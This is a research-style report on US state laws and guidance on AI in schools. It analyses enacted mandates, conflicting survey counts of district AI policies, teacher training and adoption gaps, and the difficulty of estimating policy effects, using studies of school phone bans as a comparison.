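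The enacted laws mostly do not specify what happens when a district fails to comply, but two bills from 2026 would have done so. One of them, West Virginia's House Bill 5205, would have required the State Board of Education to write model policies that applied automatically to any district that had not adopted a compliant policy by July 2027. It would also have made some state funding depend on compliance.

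The automatic default is clever because the state would not need to punish boards that did nothing. They would just get the state's policy. But someone at the state level would still have to read each local policy and decide whether it complied, and many state agencies have no one whose main job is AI. A default policy may also have little effect in a school where no one has read it.

South Carolina's House Bill 5253 would have gone much further. It would have required written consent from parents, yearly public disclosure of the AI tools a school uses, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It would also have barred AI from replacing licensed teachers in core instruction or grading. Schools would have had to comply to take part in state-funded education programmes, and parents could have sued for damages or for a court order to stop a violation.

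A right to sue lets parents enforce the law themselves, so it works even in a state where the agency is short of staff or reluctant to confront districts. The *William A.* case shows that one family's lawsuit can set a rule for four states. But damages and legal fees come out of school budgets, and the parents best able to sue are not necessarily those whose children most need protection. A cautious board might also ban AI altogether to avoid lawsuits, which would satisfy the law without teaching students anything about AI.

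Neither bill seems to have become law. FutureEd's tracker, updated on 10 June 2026, names seven of the 11 laws enacted in that year's sessions, and neither bill is among the seven. Both legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then. In late May, Ortiz ranked Idaho's law as the most comprehensive, and probably wouldn't have done so if South Carolina's bill had passed.

### Why one count is 11 and another is 24

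Education Week's tracker *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025) listed at least 11 states with "a comprehensive policy" on AI in schools as of its last update on 16 November 2026. In May, Ortiz had counted 24 states with AI education laws. Laws passed after May cannot explain the gap, because the earlier count is the larger one.

Ortiz counts any state that has enacted an AI education law or adopted a resolution since 2025, across six areas that include research, teacher training, careers and pilot programmes. Georgia's Senate, for example, adopted a resolution creating a committee to study the effects of social media and AI on children. New Mexico's legislature passed a measure asking its own staff to convene a working group and write a report. Neither measure requires schools to do anything, and Ortiz notes that New Mexico law "does not define the state's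 approach to AI in public education".

The starting date also affects the count. Tennessee, the first state to require every school board to have an AI policy, passed its mandate in 2024, so it belongs among the 24 only if it has enacted something else since. The brief cites Ohio's and Illinois's laws as examples of a legislature directing a state agency to write guidance, and Tennessee's and Arkansas's as its examples of duties on districts. Ohio's law does both, so a researcher who sorted the states by those examples would group Ohio with Illinois, where districts have no duty.

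Education Week's count is closer to the number of mandates but probably doesn't equal it. The seven mandates in the table and Florida's rule make eight. If Education Week includes all of them, the other three or more must be mandates missing from the table or states such as Illinois, whose law binds only the agency. FutureEd's figure of 11 matches Education Week's only by coincidence, since it counts laws rather than states and covers a single year. Two of the 11 laws are from Utah, and another, from Alabama, makes computer science with some AI content a graduation requirement.

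Few of the mandates are old enough to have affected schools for long. Tennessee's, the oldest, has applied only since the 2024–25 school year.

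## What districts and schools did, 2024 to 2026

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reports, from a survey of principals, that teachers were using generative AI in 90 percent of American schools by June 2025, but most schools still had no written policy on it. Hardly any district outside Tennessee was legally required to adopt an AI policy at that point, so these years provide the best available record of what schools did when their states gave them only advice or no guidance at all.

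### How fast teachers took it up

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Campos and Singleton invited the principals of 73,239 public and private schools to answer a questionnaire, and 1,254 did. Each principal said whether teachers at the school were using generative AI by June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and whether staff had received any training on it by then. Teachers were using it in 6 percent of schools by June 2022, about 20 percent by June 2023 and 90 percent by June 2025. By June 2025, staff in 64 percent of schools had received some training.

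The 6 percent cannot refer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months later. A few teachers may have used earlier writing programs, but some principals probably misremembered, since they were asked more than three years later. The later figures are more reliable, but they are shares of schools, and a school counts even if only some of its teachers use AI. The same principals estimated that 37 percent of their teachers used AI for lesson planning. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) cites a separate poll from July 2025 in which 61 percent of teachers said they used AI tools at least a little.

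Only 1.7 percent of the invited principals responded. Campos and Singleton weighted the responses to match all schools on characteristics such as income and race. They also offered some principals, chosen at random, between $5 and $20 to take part. The payments raised the response rate from 1.3 percent to as much as 1.9 percent, and the differences between types of school stayed about the same. This check is limited because it compares the 1.3 percent of principals who respond without payment with the additional half a percent or so who respond when paid, and it reveals little about the other 98 percent. Principals who answer an email about AI may well run schools that use more of it.

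### How far the spread was "bottom-up"

Campos and Singleton write that AI spread through schools in a "decentralized, bottom-up manner", based mostly on evidence of what schools lacked. Teachers' use of AI outpaced their training, and 58 percent of principals reported having no written policy on generative AI. Seventy-six percent had no licence for an AI tutoring platform, and 67 percent had not spent federal pandemic aid on AI. Few schools tried to stop students from using AI. Forty-eight percent encouraged its use within clear rules, and another 46 percent discouraged it without banning it.

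These figures show that districts did not generally decide on AI, train their teachers and then introduce the software. They are weaker evidence that teachers took it up on their own. A principal who reports no written policy hasn't said who brought the software in, and when Diliberti and colleagues surveyed teachers in autumn 2023, more of them used AI because somebody had provided or recommended it than because they had sought it out. The share of schools that encourage AI within clear rules is also larger than the share with a written policy, which is at most 42 percent, so some of the local leadership must have come from principals who set rules without a formal policy.

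The survey also can't show whether schools in states with guidance behaved differently, because none of its eight modules covers state guidance. The best evidence is from California, whose education department has published guidance since September 2023. PACE, a centre for research on California's education policy, interviewed district staff for a 2026 brief and still found that individuals' use of AI often outpaced their district's policy and support.

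### Use without integration

Campos and Singleton distinguish use, which is people working with AI tools, from integration, which is the policies, training and routines a school builds around them. They explain why the two come apart with a small model. In simplified form, a school's gain from AI is

V = A × [Λ + B(I) − C]

A is 1 if the school uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. Λ is what staff gain from AI without any support, for example when a teacher drafts a worksheet in five minutes. I is the school's level of integration, B is the extra benefit from integration, and C is the money and staff time it takes. If Λ is above zero, people will use AI even where the school spends nothing on integration. The school starts to invest only when the first hour of training, or the first page of policy, brings more benefit than the money and time it takes. The model therefore predicts the nearly universal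 use and patchy support that the survey found.

The model also assumes that integration is worth more as AI gets better. Campos and Singleton cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) on the separate question of whether integration improves learning. Some of the high-school mathematics students in the experiment got plain access to an AI tutor, while others got a version designed to stop them from letting it do the work. Plain access could harm their learning. Among the principals surveyed, 25 percent believed AI had already improved learning at their school, and about 30 percent believed it had not.

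To compare schools, Campos and Singleton built an index from seven measures:

- whether the school has a written AI policy, and how many topics it covers
- whether it encourages students to use AI, with clear rules
- how early its teachers began using AI
- how many of four administrative tasks the principal uses AI for
- whether the principal expects extensive use within three years
- whether the school has a licence for AI tutoring
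- whether staff have received training, with an extra point for better training

They put the seven measures on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result so that the average school scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

Only three of the index's seven measures, the policy, the tutoring licence and the training, cover what a school has put in place for AI. The other four measure use, expectations or a permissive attitude. A primary school that considered chatbots carefully and decided against them would therefore score low, as would one that never discussed them. Campos and Singleton partly answer this objection by recalculating the index from the policy, licence and training measures alone, and report similar gaps between schools.

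### Which schools lag

Schools with poorer students score lower on the index. Their scores fall by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of disadvantage, which is roughly 27 percentage points more students eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. This difference is small and would move a school from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile. The gap remains when Campos and Singleton compare only schools within the same state, so differences between states, including their guidance, cannot explain it.

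The gaps between types of school are larger. Charter schools score 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations below other public schools, and private schools 0.39 to 0.44 below. The average private school would rank at about the 35th percentile of public schools. The charter estimate comes from only 87 schools. Charter and private schools have more freedom than district schools, so they should be ahead if freedom from bureaucracy mattered most. Campos and Singleton suggest that this freedom doesn't replace what a district provides, though private schools may have other priorities.

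Money doesn't explain much of the lag. The best predictor of a high score is the principal's belief that AI has improved learning. Schools whose principals believe this score about half a standard deviation higher. This is partly circular, because these principals are also likely to use AI themselves and to expect more of it, and both raise the score. Schools where teachers champion AI score about 0.2 higher, and the 13 percent that spent pandemic aid on AI score about 0.25 higher. The obstacles principals name, such as cost and teachers' lack of skill, hardly predict the score. None of these factors explains the gap between richer and poorer schools, because poorer schools don't lack them.

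District size accounts for some of the disadvantage gap. When Campos and Singleton compare schools in districts of similar size, the gap shrinks from about 0.11 to about 0.07. Adding spending per pupil changes little. Size plausibly matters because a large district can write one policy and run one training course for a hundred schools, while a district with three schools needs almost as much work to cover three. The estimate is rough, because the direct relationship between district size and the index is itself imprecise. Still, it suggests that early districts are more likely to be large than rich, which matters when comparing them with late ones.

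### How many schools have a policy

In surveys from the same winter, the share of schools or districts with AI rules ranged from 18 to 79 percent. The highest figure comes from a Consortium for School Networking (CoSN) survey of 607 district technology leaders in 44 states, conducted between 14 January and 1 March 2026 (CoSN, 2026). *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (CoSN, 2026) reports that 79 percent had guidelines on generative AI, up from 57 percent a year earlier.

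The lowest figure comes from a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and early March, reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026). Eighteen percent had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI, 48 percent had received only informal guidance, and 34 percent had received none.

OSSE, the education agency of Washington, D.C., surveyed the bodies that run the city's public schools. *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026) reports that 45 percent of them had written guidance for staff and 34 percent had written guidance for students. RAND asked similar questions in the 2024–25 school year, and eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) reports that 45 percent of principals had an AI policy in their school or district, while 34 percent of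 teachers knew of a policy on AI and academic integrity.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | Any guidelines on generative AI, including additions to older policies | 79% |
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | A new policy specific to AI | 38% |
| Principals (Campos and Singleton) | A written policy specifically on generative AI | At most 42% |
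| Principals, 2024–25 (eSchool News) | A school or district policy on AI use | 45% |
| Local agencies in D.C. (OSSE) | Written guidance or policy for staff | 45% |
| Local agencies in D.C. (OSSE) | Written guidance or policy for students | 34% |
| Teachers, 2024–25 (eSchool News) | A policy on AI and academic integrity | 34% |
| Teachers (Ash and Senseman) | Formal guidance on any of ten work tasks | 18% |

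Survey wording explains most of the gap between the technology leaders' answers and the principals'. CoSN let respondents select several kinds of guideline, and the most common, at 56 percent, was an acceptable-use policy, which sets rules for school computers and accounts. A district that had added a sentence about chatbots to that policy could count itself among the 79 percent. Only 38 percent had written a new policy for AI, which is close to what principals reported, though the two groups may not mean quite the same thing by a policy.

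The teachers' figure is lower because Gallup asked about guidance on ten tasks in teachers' own work, such as grading or preparing lessons. If a district adds AI to its acceptable-use policy and to the plagiarism section of its student handbook, its technology director will report two kinds of guideline. A teacher there who wants to know whether to grade essays with ChatGPT will find no answer in either document, and can truthfully report having no formal guidance. For each task, fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance, and 58 percent had no guidance of any kind on grading.

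Survey respondents also differ in what they know. A technology director probably helped write the guidelines, while teachers know only about the ones they received. Some teachers whose only guidance was a conversation with a colleague or a shared habit may work in districts with a policy they have never seen. In RAND's 2024–25 surveys, most teachers who did know of a policy on AI and academic integrity called it limited rather than clear, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*, reports that only 6 percent of teachers in Stanford's AI Index said their school's policy was clear.

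Students are even further removed from the people who write the rules. While 48 percent of principals told Campos and Singleton that their school encouraged AI for learning, including help with homework, only 9 percent of middle-school students and 7 percent of high-school students told RAND that their school permits AI for homework, K-12 Dive reports. Many students may have had teachers with different rules, and if so, a simple "yes" would have been inaccurate.

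In Washington, D.C., only 39 of the 69 local agencies answered, so the 45 and 34 percent figures represent about 17 and 13 agencies. Most of the city's agencies are charter schools, and each counts once however many schools it runs. Charter schools nationally have less AI integration than district schools, so one would expect the city's figures to be lower than CoSN's.

These figures are all correct, but only comparisons within one survey show how much has changed. RAND found that 18 percent of principals had any AI guidance in 2023–24, with 13 percent in the poorest schools and 25 percent in the least poor. The 45 percent a year later is a large rise. RAND surveyed district leaders again in spring 2026, this time approaching every regular public school district in the country (Master, Setodji and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Documentation for the Thirteenth American School District Panel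 Survey*). That survey should allow better comparisons between states than a panel of a few hundred districts.

### Training

Training spread faster than policy, though most of it was limited. RAND found that 23 percent of districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48 percent by autumn 2024, Education Week reported. In the 2024 survey, 67 percent of low-poverty districts had trained teachers, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty ones. Nearly all the district leaders said the training was optional, according to K-12 Dive.

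*AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) presents RAND's figures for 2025–26. It is a presentation by researchers at CRPE, which runs the district survey with RAND. Eighty-seven percent of high-income districts and 62 percent of low-income districts provided AI training. Low-income districts were roughly where high-income districts had been a year earlier, and the gap had narrowed by only about three percentage points. Fifty-five percent of teachers had received AI training from their school or district, but only 2 percent had received a substantial amount. Just 19 percent of students said their teachers had taught them how to use AI for schoolwork, while 62 percent used it for homework.

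Campos and Singleton's 64 percent includes every school whose staff had received any training, which could mean one optional workshop. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (Government Technology, 2026) reports similar results for 2024–25 from a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. Eighty-five percent of teachers had used AI, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school.

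What teachers learn about AI depends on who trains them. Chris Chism, superintendent of the Pearl school district in Mississippi, wrote the district's training himself and built small chatbots for teachers, including one that drafts lesson plans to match state standards. Melissa Diliberti of RAND told Education Week that sessions led by district leaders may suit teachers' needs better but vary in quality.

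### What the local policies say

Jody Britten examined the content of AI policies, which surveys only count, in *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (2026). Britten, interim head of the AI and Education Studio, which works with districts, coded public documents from 122 districts, charter schools and individual schools in 38 states on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the policy does | Share | Number |
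|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI encouraged | Promotes AI as a learning tool, teaches about it and gives students and staff open access | 3.3% | 4 |
| 2. Guided integration | Sets out a formal framework with approved uses, privacy rules and an introduction for staff and students | 27.9% | 34 |
| 3. Teacher directed | Allows AI only when the teacher authorises it | 44.3% | 54 |
| 4. Restrictive | Limits AI tightly, often to approved tools, and stresses penalties for cheating | 17.2% | 21 |
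| 5. Prohibited | Bans AI or treats it as plagiarism, with no authorised use | 7.4% | 9 |

The middle of the scale is probably the most reliable part. Nearly half the documents leave the decision to individual teachers, as Columbus's policy does. The drawback, as Britten points out, is that two students in the same building can have opposite rules because they have different teachers.

The boundaries between levels are less clear. Level 3 covers policies that let students use AI only when a teacher authorises it, but Level 4's definition also includes policies that require the teacher's permission. Ohio's model policy lets teachers decide, restricts everyone to approved tools and sets up a workgroup, so a district that adopted it could plausibly land at Level 2, 3 or 4. Memon and colleagues had two people code every state document and reported how often the two agreed. Britten reports no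 such check and does not explain how the AI and Education Studio chose the 122 districts from the thousands in the country.

The database assigns every organisation a level but has no level for those without a policy, so it can't be used to find how many districts have a formal AI policy at all, which is one of the questions Britten begins with. Its summary also overstates the share that restrict or prohibit AI, giving "nearly 30%" when Levels 4 and 5 add up to 24.6 percent. A later heading in the same article gives "nearly 1 in 4".

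The comparisons between states are the weakest part. The database has 122 cases in 38 states, or about three per state. Britten gives Texas, which has more than a thousand districts, an average of 5.0, meaning that every Texas organisation in the database bans AI. Florida's average of 4.5 could come from only two districts. The regional averages, 3.2 in the Midwest and 2.7 in the Northeast, rest on more cases, but a half-point difference is weak evidence when the levels of the scale are blurred.

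Britten also concludes that districts adopt policies when state guidance becomes a legal mandate, but gives no figures for this. The article appeared on 13 July 2026, twelve days after Ohio's deadline. The database probably contains only a few policies from Tennessee, the only state whose mandate had been in force for two years.

Bans are rare in every source. Britten reports a rate of 7.4 percent, about 6 percent of principals in Campos and Singleton said their school prohibited student use, and 1 percent of CoSN's technology leaders said their district banned AI. The technology leaders were describing their district's approach to AI in general, including staff use, which few districts would forbid. All three figures predate the summer of 2026. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) describes growing public concern and new bans in the months before Los Angeles again blocked generative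 AI on student devices.

### Do districts use what their states publish?

Britten found that 63 percent of the 122 organisations (about 77) are in states whose education department had published AI guidance, but only 15.6 percent of the 122 (about 19) refer to state guidance in their own documents. If all 19 are in states with guidance, about a quarter of the organisations that could have cited their state's guidance did so.

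That is still low, but citations are a poor measure of use because student handbooks and board policies rarely have footnotes. Cleveland's board took whole sections from Ohio's model policy, which a reader would discover only by comparing the two texts. Some local documents may also be older than their state's guidance and so could not have cited it. The 15.6 percent is best understood as a minimum for the share that used state guidance in some way.

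State guidance can also affect schools that never quote it. Justin Wax, a junior-high principal in Denham Springs, Louisiana, told Langreo that the state's 2024 guidance lets teachers see for themselves whether a use is acceptable, so they decide "whether I want to use this, not whether I can".

Waiting for state guidance can delay a school's own policy. In May 2026 Streator Township High School in Illinois had no formal AI guidance, and the assistant principal, Nick McGurk, said the leaders were waiting for the state board so that they wouldn't have to write a policy and then rewrite it. Some teachers there felt "a little bit lost". The state published its 409-page guidance six weeks later. Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD, which trains teachers in educational technology, thinks districts often need to translate state guidance anyway, because it tends to be too broad or to address policy rather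 than classroom practice.

### Where the wording comes from

Districts that don't start from their state's document rarely write an AI policy from scratch. They most likely start with a text from their state's school boards association, as in Tennessee. An association's text fits the format of a board's other policies, and a lawyer has usually reviewed it.

In Montana, the school boards association's influence on district policy may be hard to separate from the state's. The state education department released voluntary guidance in October 2025, developed with the Montana Digital Academy. The Montana School Boards Association then worked with both to produce template policy text, according to *Does Your Montana District Need a Formal AI Policy Yet?*, a blog post by a company that sells services to schools. If that account is right, a board that adopts the template is using text the state helped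 write, but Britten's method would record the district as ignoring state guidance if its policy didn't mention the state.

In Ohio the text moved in the opposite direction. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI In Education Model Policy* took its definition of an "AI tool" from the association, so if two Ohio districts use that definition, the shared wording doesn't show whether they copied the state or the association. The policy's footnotes trace the neighbouring definitions to a federal statute and a Kent State University rule in the Ohio Administrative Code.

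Districts also borrow from one another, as several in Washington state did from Peninsula, and some now use AI to draft their policies. In the Mountain View School District in California, high-school students who work as technology interns built a chatbot that helps draft the district's AI policies, according to Pineapple Report's *New Data Shows More Districts Are Adopting AI*. Nobody has counted how many districts rely on each of these sources. A good start would be to compare Britten's 122 documents with the associations' templates and the state models, as Memon and colleagues compared state documents with one another.

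### The districts that went furthest

CRPE has followed a group of "early adopter" districts since 2023. For a study by Dusseault and colleagues, its researchers considered more than 100 districts, drew on 45 in 20 states and interviewed 30 people in 14 of them. One district was promoting AI to all its teachers and students while deliberately holding back a policy until both groups had experimented thoroughly, even though early adopters are where one would most expect careful policy to come first. Another built its own secure platform, where staff and students can use several leading AI models, instead of choosing a single tool.

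Most of the early adopters use AI to improve the kind of schooling they already offered. The few trying to change it have had to do so largely on their own, because the networks and consultants that help districts manage AI's risks don't yet know how to redesign lessons around it. The researchers picked the early adopters for their enthusiasm, so the group shows what is possible in a willing district more than what a typical one will do.

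Districts asked their states to set standards for what students should know about AI, check products, negotiate prices and fund trials. Between 55 and 69 percent of CoSN's technology leaders wanted non-binding state guidance on each of seven areas, such as tools for teaching or student safety, and no more than 18 percent wanted a mandate in any of them. One leader feared that a mandate would come without the money to carry it out. In D.C., the agencies ranked model policies for teaching and for data privacy as the most useful help the city could give, and ranked "no state-level support needed" last.

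One New Mexico district in CRPE's study said state funding for licences was critical to its decision to adopt Amira, the reading program the state requires for early-grade tests. The state drove this use of AI through its testing rule and its funding.

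## What the differences between states can and cannot prove

More schools have adopted an AI policy each year since 2023, mostly in states that didn't require one. If the number of policies rises after a state passes a mandate, some of the new ones would probably have appeared anyway. A researcher can estimate how many by looking at what districts did over the same period in states without a mandate.

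### An invented example

Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. Take two imaginary groups of states in which 40 percent of districts have a written AI policy. One group then passes mandates. Two years later, 95 percent of its districts have a policy, compared with 60 percent in the other group. The apparent effect of the mandates is the rise in the first group minus the rise in the second:

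effect = (95 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 55 − 20 = 35 points

Subtracting the second rise removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the release of a better chatbot in every state on the same day. It also removes the effect of the federal executive orders of 2025 and early 2026, which produced a national framework for AI in education, according to the Education Commission of the States. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, because the method also allows for lasting differences between them, such as one having richer districts.

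The calculation assumes that, without mandates, the share in the mandate states would have risen by 20 points, as it did in the other states. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether the share changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years. The calculation also assumes that the mandates had no effect on the other states.

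If the second assumption is wrong, and half of the 20-point rise in the other states came from copying policies in the mandate states, the share there would have risen by only 10 points without any mandates. The mandates' effect would then be 55 − 10 = 45 points, and the simple calculation would understate it.

Now suppose nobody copied, but the share in the mandate states was already rising 10 points faster than elsewhere before they passed any law. It would have risen 30 points without the mandates, so their effect was 55 − 30 = 25 points.

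| What is true of the imaginary states | Rise the mandate states would have had anyway | Real effect of the mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Same path, no copying | 20 points | 35 points |
| Half the rise elsewhere was copying | 10 points | 45 points |
| Mandate states were already rising 10 points faster | 30 points | 25 points |
| Both of these problems at once | 20 points | 35 points |

In the last row the two errors cancel, so the researcher gets the right answer by luck. All four rows fit the same survey results, so a bigger survey of the same kind would not help the researcher choose between them. That requires knowing how fast policies were spreading before the laws and where districts got the text of their policies.

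Real mandates also start at different times. Tennessee's law took effect in 2024, Ohio's deadline was in 2026 and Oklahoma's is in 2027. A researcher can make a separate comparison for each state and then average the results, but should compare each state only with states that have no mandate yet. Suppose Tennessee's mandate adds five percentage points a year to the share of teachers with AI training, and is still doing so in 2026. If Tennessee serves as the comparison for Ohio that year, the researcher treats those five points as growth Ohio would have had anyway, and underestimates the effect of Ohio's mandate by five points. Older statistical models often included such comparisons without the researcher noticing.

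### Where the real states differ from the imaginary ones

Legislatures choose when to pass a mandate, which can bias the estimate. The estimated effect will be too high if they act where districts are already writing policies, as in the third row of the table, and too low if they act because districts are lagging. Some Ohio districts were ahead of the law. Worthington City Schools adopted a policy in February 2025, months before the legislature passed the mandate, Government Technology reported, and Columbus was already working on one. Two districts are too few to show a trend, so a researcher would need the share of all Ohio districts with a policy in each earlier year.

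Because Ohio's districts knew about the deadline a year in advance, the "before" measurement has to come from before the law passed, or earlier still if districts could anticipate the law.

Copying is a bigger problem for studies of guidance than for studies of mandates. Anyone can download the documents, so a district in a state that has published nothing can follow Washington's guidance or the TeachAI toolkit. A study that counts such a district as having no guidance will underestimate the effect of guidance.

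The dates are often uncertain too, since Memon and colleagues found no version history in most state documents. A researcher who dated Oregon's guidance from its latest version would count almost three years with guidance as years without it.

Even with the right dates, the documents differ so much in length and advice that an average effect across all of them would describe no actual document. The same document can also have different effects in different schools. Campos and Singleton express this as

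τ(P, I) = Y(P, I) − Y(0, I)

A policy's effect on an outcome such as learning is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome in the same school without it. If that effect depends on how far a school has built training and routines around AI, a study in a state whose schools have plenty of training may be a poor guide to a state whose schools have little. Laws also combine several measures. Maryland's 2026 law requires districts to adopt policies and requires the state to train educators and write a rubric for evaluating AI tools, according to K-12 Dive. A change in Maryland's classrooms could come from any of these.

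Some states changed other school rules at the same time as their AI policies. Ohio's budget, for example, included both a school-day phone ban and the AI policy requirement. If Ohio's test scores or number of cheating cases change over the next two years, either rule could be responsible. Phone rules may even affect AI use directly. Campos and Singleton found suggestive evidence that teachers use AI less in schools with strict phone restrictions, though they can't explain why. A state law limiting screen time in class would also make the effects of AI policy harder to isolate, because it could reduce students' use of AI regardless of the state's AI policy.

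Software changes don't always cancel out either. According to Memon and colleagues, the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Google would turn off search for schools that block AI entirely. If district bans are more common in one group of states than the other, the effect of Google's decision will look like an effect of state policy.

Few states have binding rules, which limits what even perfect data could show. Ohio has more than 600 districts, but they share a legislature, an education department and much of their news. The uncertainty in the result for one state has two parts:

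variance = s² + d²/n

The first part, s, is how much a whole state drifts for reasons unrelated to the law. The second, d, is how much its districts differ from one another, and n is the number of districts in the survey. A larger survey shrinks only the second part. If states typically drift about eight points apart over two years, a ten-point gap between Ohio and the other states would be unremarkable, even if the researcher had surveyed every district in Ohio. A researcher who treated the 600 districts as independent experiments would calculate a margin of error of about four points and wrongly conclude that the law had worked.

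Finally, few surveys are large enough to describe individual states. RAND's autumn 2023 survey covered 231 districts, fewer than five per state. The Arkansas edition of Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) draws on a national survey of just over 2,000 teachers. More than 300 of them were in Arkansas, which leaves an average of about 35 in each of the other states. A percentage based on 35 teachers has a margin of error of about 17 points, compared with about 6 points for Arkansas. Arkansas passed its mandate in 2025, so a second sample of that size would show how its teachers' answers had changed, but no other state would have a sample as large for comparison.

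### What anyone has estimated so far

Five web searches and two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that estimates how state AI guidance or mandates affect schools. The searches did not cover newspapers or the medical index PubMed, and they could have missed a very recent paper. The main studies of state guidance don't attempt such an estimate. Memon and colleagues leave the effect on classrooms to future work, and Harrison and colleagues did not evaluate student outcomes.

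Britten's conclusion that mandates lead districts to adopt policies comes closest to claiming an effect, but she coded each organisation's documents only once, so the database can't show whether the mandates or the policies came first. She also found that districts in states with guidance are not reliably more open to AI than districts elsewhere. This could mean that guidance has no effect, or it could equally mean that guidance makes some districts more open to AI and others more careful.

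A little evidence suggests that state documents affect what districts write. *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documents of 50 of Virginia's 131 school divisions, as the state calls its districts. In January 2024, the governor's Executive Order 30 had directed the state to issue guidelines on AI in schools. Many division documents echo its language, including principles like "Do not Harm". That phrase is common in AI ethics, so some divisions may have found it elsewhere. A more unusual phrase would be better evidence of the state's influence, but the wording of a document reveals little about what happens in lessons.

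A more widely quoted finding comes from the national edition of Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), which reports that schools with an AI policy had a 26 percent greater "AI dividend", the hours saved per teacher. The Walton Family Foundation, Gallup's partner on the study, presented this under the heading "School Policies Drive Adoption — and Impact". It added that 70 percent of teachers in schools with a policy had used AI in the past year, compared with 60 percent in schools without one.

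The word "drive" is too strong for the survey's evidence. Gallup compared schools with and without a policy at one point in time. A school where many teachers already use AI has more reason to write a policy, as in Peninsula, where teachers asked for one. Teachers who use AI are also more likely to know whether their school has a policy, so two teachers in the same building could give different answers. Teachers estimated the hours themselves, and enthusiasts may have overestimated.

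The two figures may also overlap. Seventy percent is about 17 percent more than 60 percent, so if Gallup averaged the hours over all teachers, including those who don't use AI, the larger number of users would account for most of the 26 percent. Each user would then save only about 8 percent more time on average.

A policy could still help, because some cautious teachers might try AI once they know they are allowed to. To find out, Gallup would have to survey teachers in the same schools before and after the schools adopt a policy, and also teachers in similar schools that adopt none. This would measure the effect of a school's own policy, but not the effect of a state's guidance or mandate, because many schools write policies without being prompted by the state, and others do nothing when the state publishes advice.

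### What the phone laws show

State laws on phones in schools should be much easier to evaluate than AI guidance, because they are binding and have known dates. Florida passed the first in 2023, and 40 more states had followed by May 2026, according to Education Next (2026). About two dozen of these laws ban phones for the whole school day (a "bell-to-bell" ban). Some of the others only require districts to write a phone policy, much as Ohio does for AI. A phone ban is also easier to observe, because people can see whether phones are put away.

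Florida's law applied to all its public schools at once, which left none in the state to serve as a comparison. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) instead compared schools within one large urban district. They used phone location data to separate schools where phone use had been high before the ban from schools where it had been low, then compared how the two groups' results changed afterwards, since the ban had more phone use to reduce in the first group. Disciplinary incidents rose at first and then fell back. Test scores improved by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year, and a drop in unexcused absences may explain much of the gain.

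Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied schools that bought lockable pouches to hold students' phones until the end of the day. They found that nobody keeps standard records of when schools change their policies, even for phones, so they got the dates from Yondr, the largest pouch company, whose records covered 4,607 public schools. They compared each year's adopters with similar schools that never bought the pouches, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's (2021) method for policies adopted at different times. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers also registered their outcomes and methods publicly in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results later.

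The pouches changed behaviour. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. Average test scores hardly moved, and the researchers could rule out gains larger than about 0.008 standard deviations over the first three years. Scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations in high schools and fell by about half as much in middle schools. These figures are from the paper's May 2026 version, which the researchers revised in September. Barshay (2026) still summarises the paper's result as "near zero" in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*.

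Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, used individual scores for about 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools, whereas Allcott and colleagues had only school averages. They found that phone pouches added about 0.01 standard deviations a year to students' progress in maths and reading, which they equate to one or two weeks of teaching. The schools that adopted pouches had not been on a different trend beforehand. Barshay thinks the gain is tiny, but Thomas Kane, one of the researchers, told her that it is good value because a pouch costs only about $25.

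The same researchers also tried to measure the effect of the state laws in force in 2025–26, which is the part of their work most relevant to AI. Reading progress was 0.015 standard deviations higher in states with bell-to-bell bans, and maths progress was 0.019 higher in states that banned phones during lessons. But states with and without bans were already on different paths before the laws, so Burland and colleagues are reluctant to say that the laws caused the gains. The size of the maths gain is another reason for doubt. Pouches and other strict school bans reduced phone misuse more than looser rules did, so one would expect a statewide ban on phones in lessons to have a smaller effect than pouches, but the estimate for maths is nearly twice as large as the one for pouches.

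Phone researchers therefore got their most convincing results by comparing schools, even though dozens of states had passed phone laws with known dates. Researchers comparing states with and without AI mandates would have fewer laws to study and worse data. As with the phone laws, the two groups of states could easily have been on different trends before the mandates, and researchers might not have the data to notice.

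### A study that could be done

A better study of AI rules would combine records of what states and districts published with a survey of classrooms, using each to answer a different question.

| Part of the study | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Archived versions of state documents | What did each state advise, and from what date? |
| Dated district policies | Did districts act before their state, and whose text did they use? |
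| The mandate deadlines of 2026 to 2028 | Does a legal duty produce more policies than advice does? |
| Methods for few mandate states | Is the change in a mandate state larger than changes that happen without a law? |
| A yearly survey of teachers and students | Does a policy change what happens in classrooms? |

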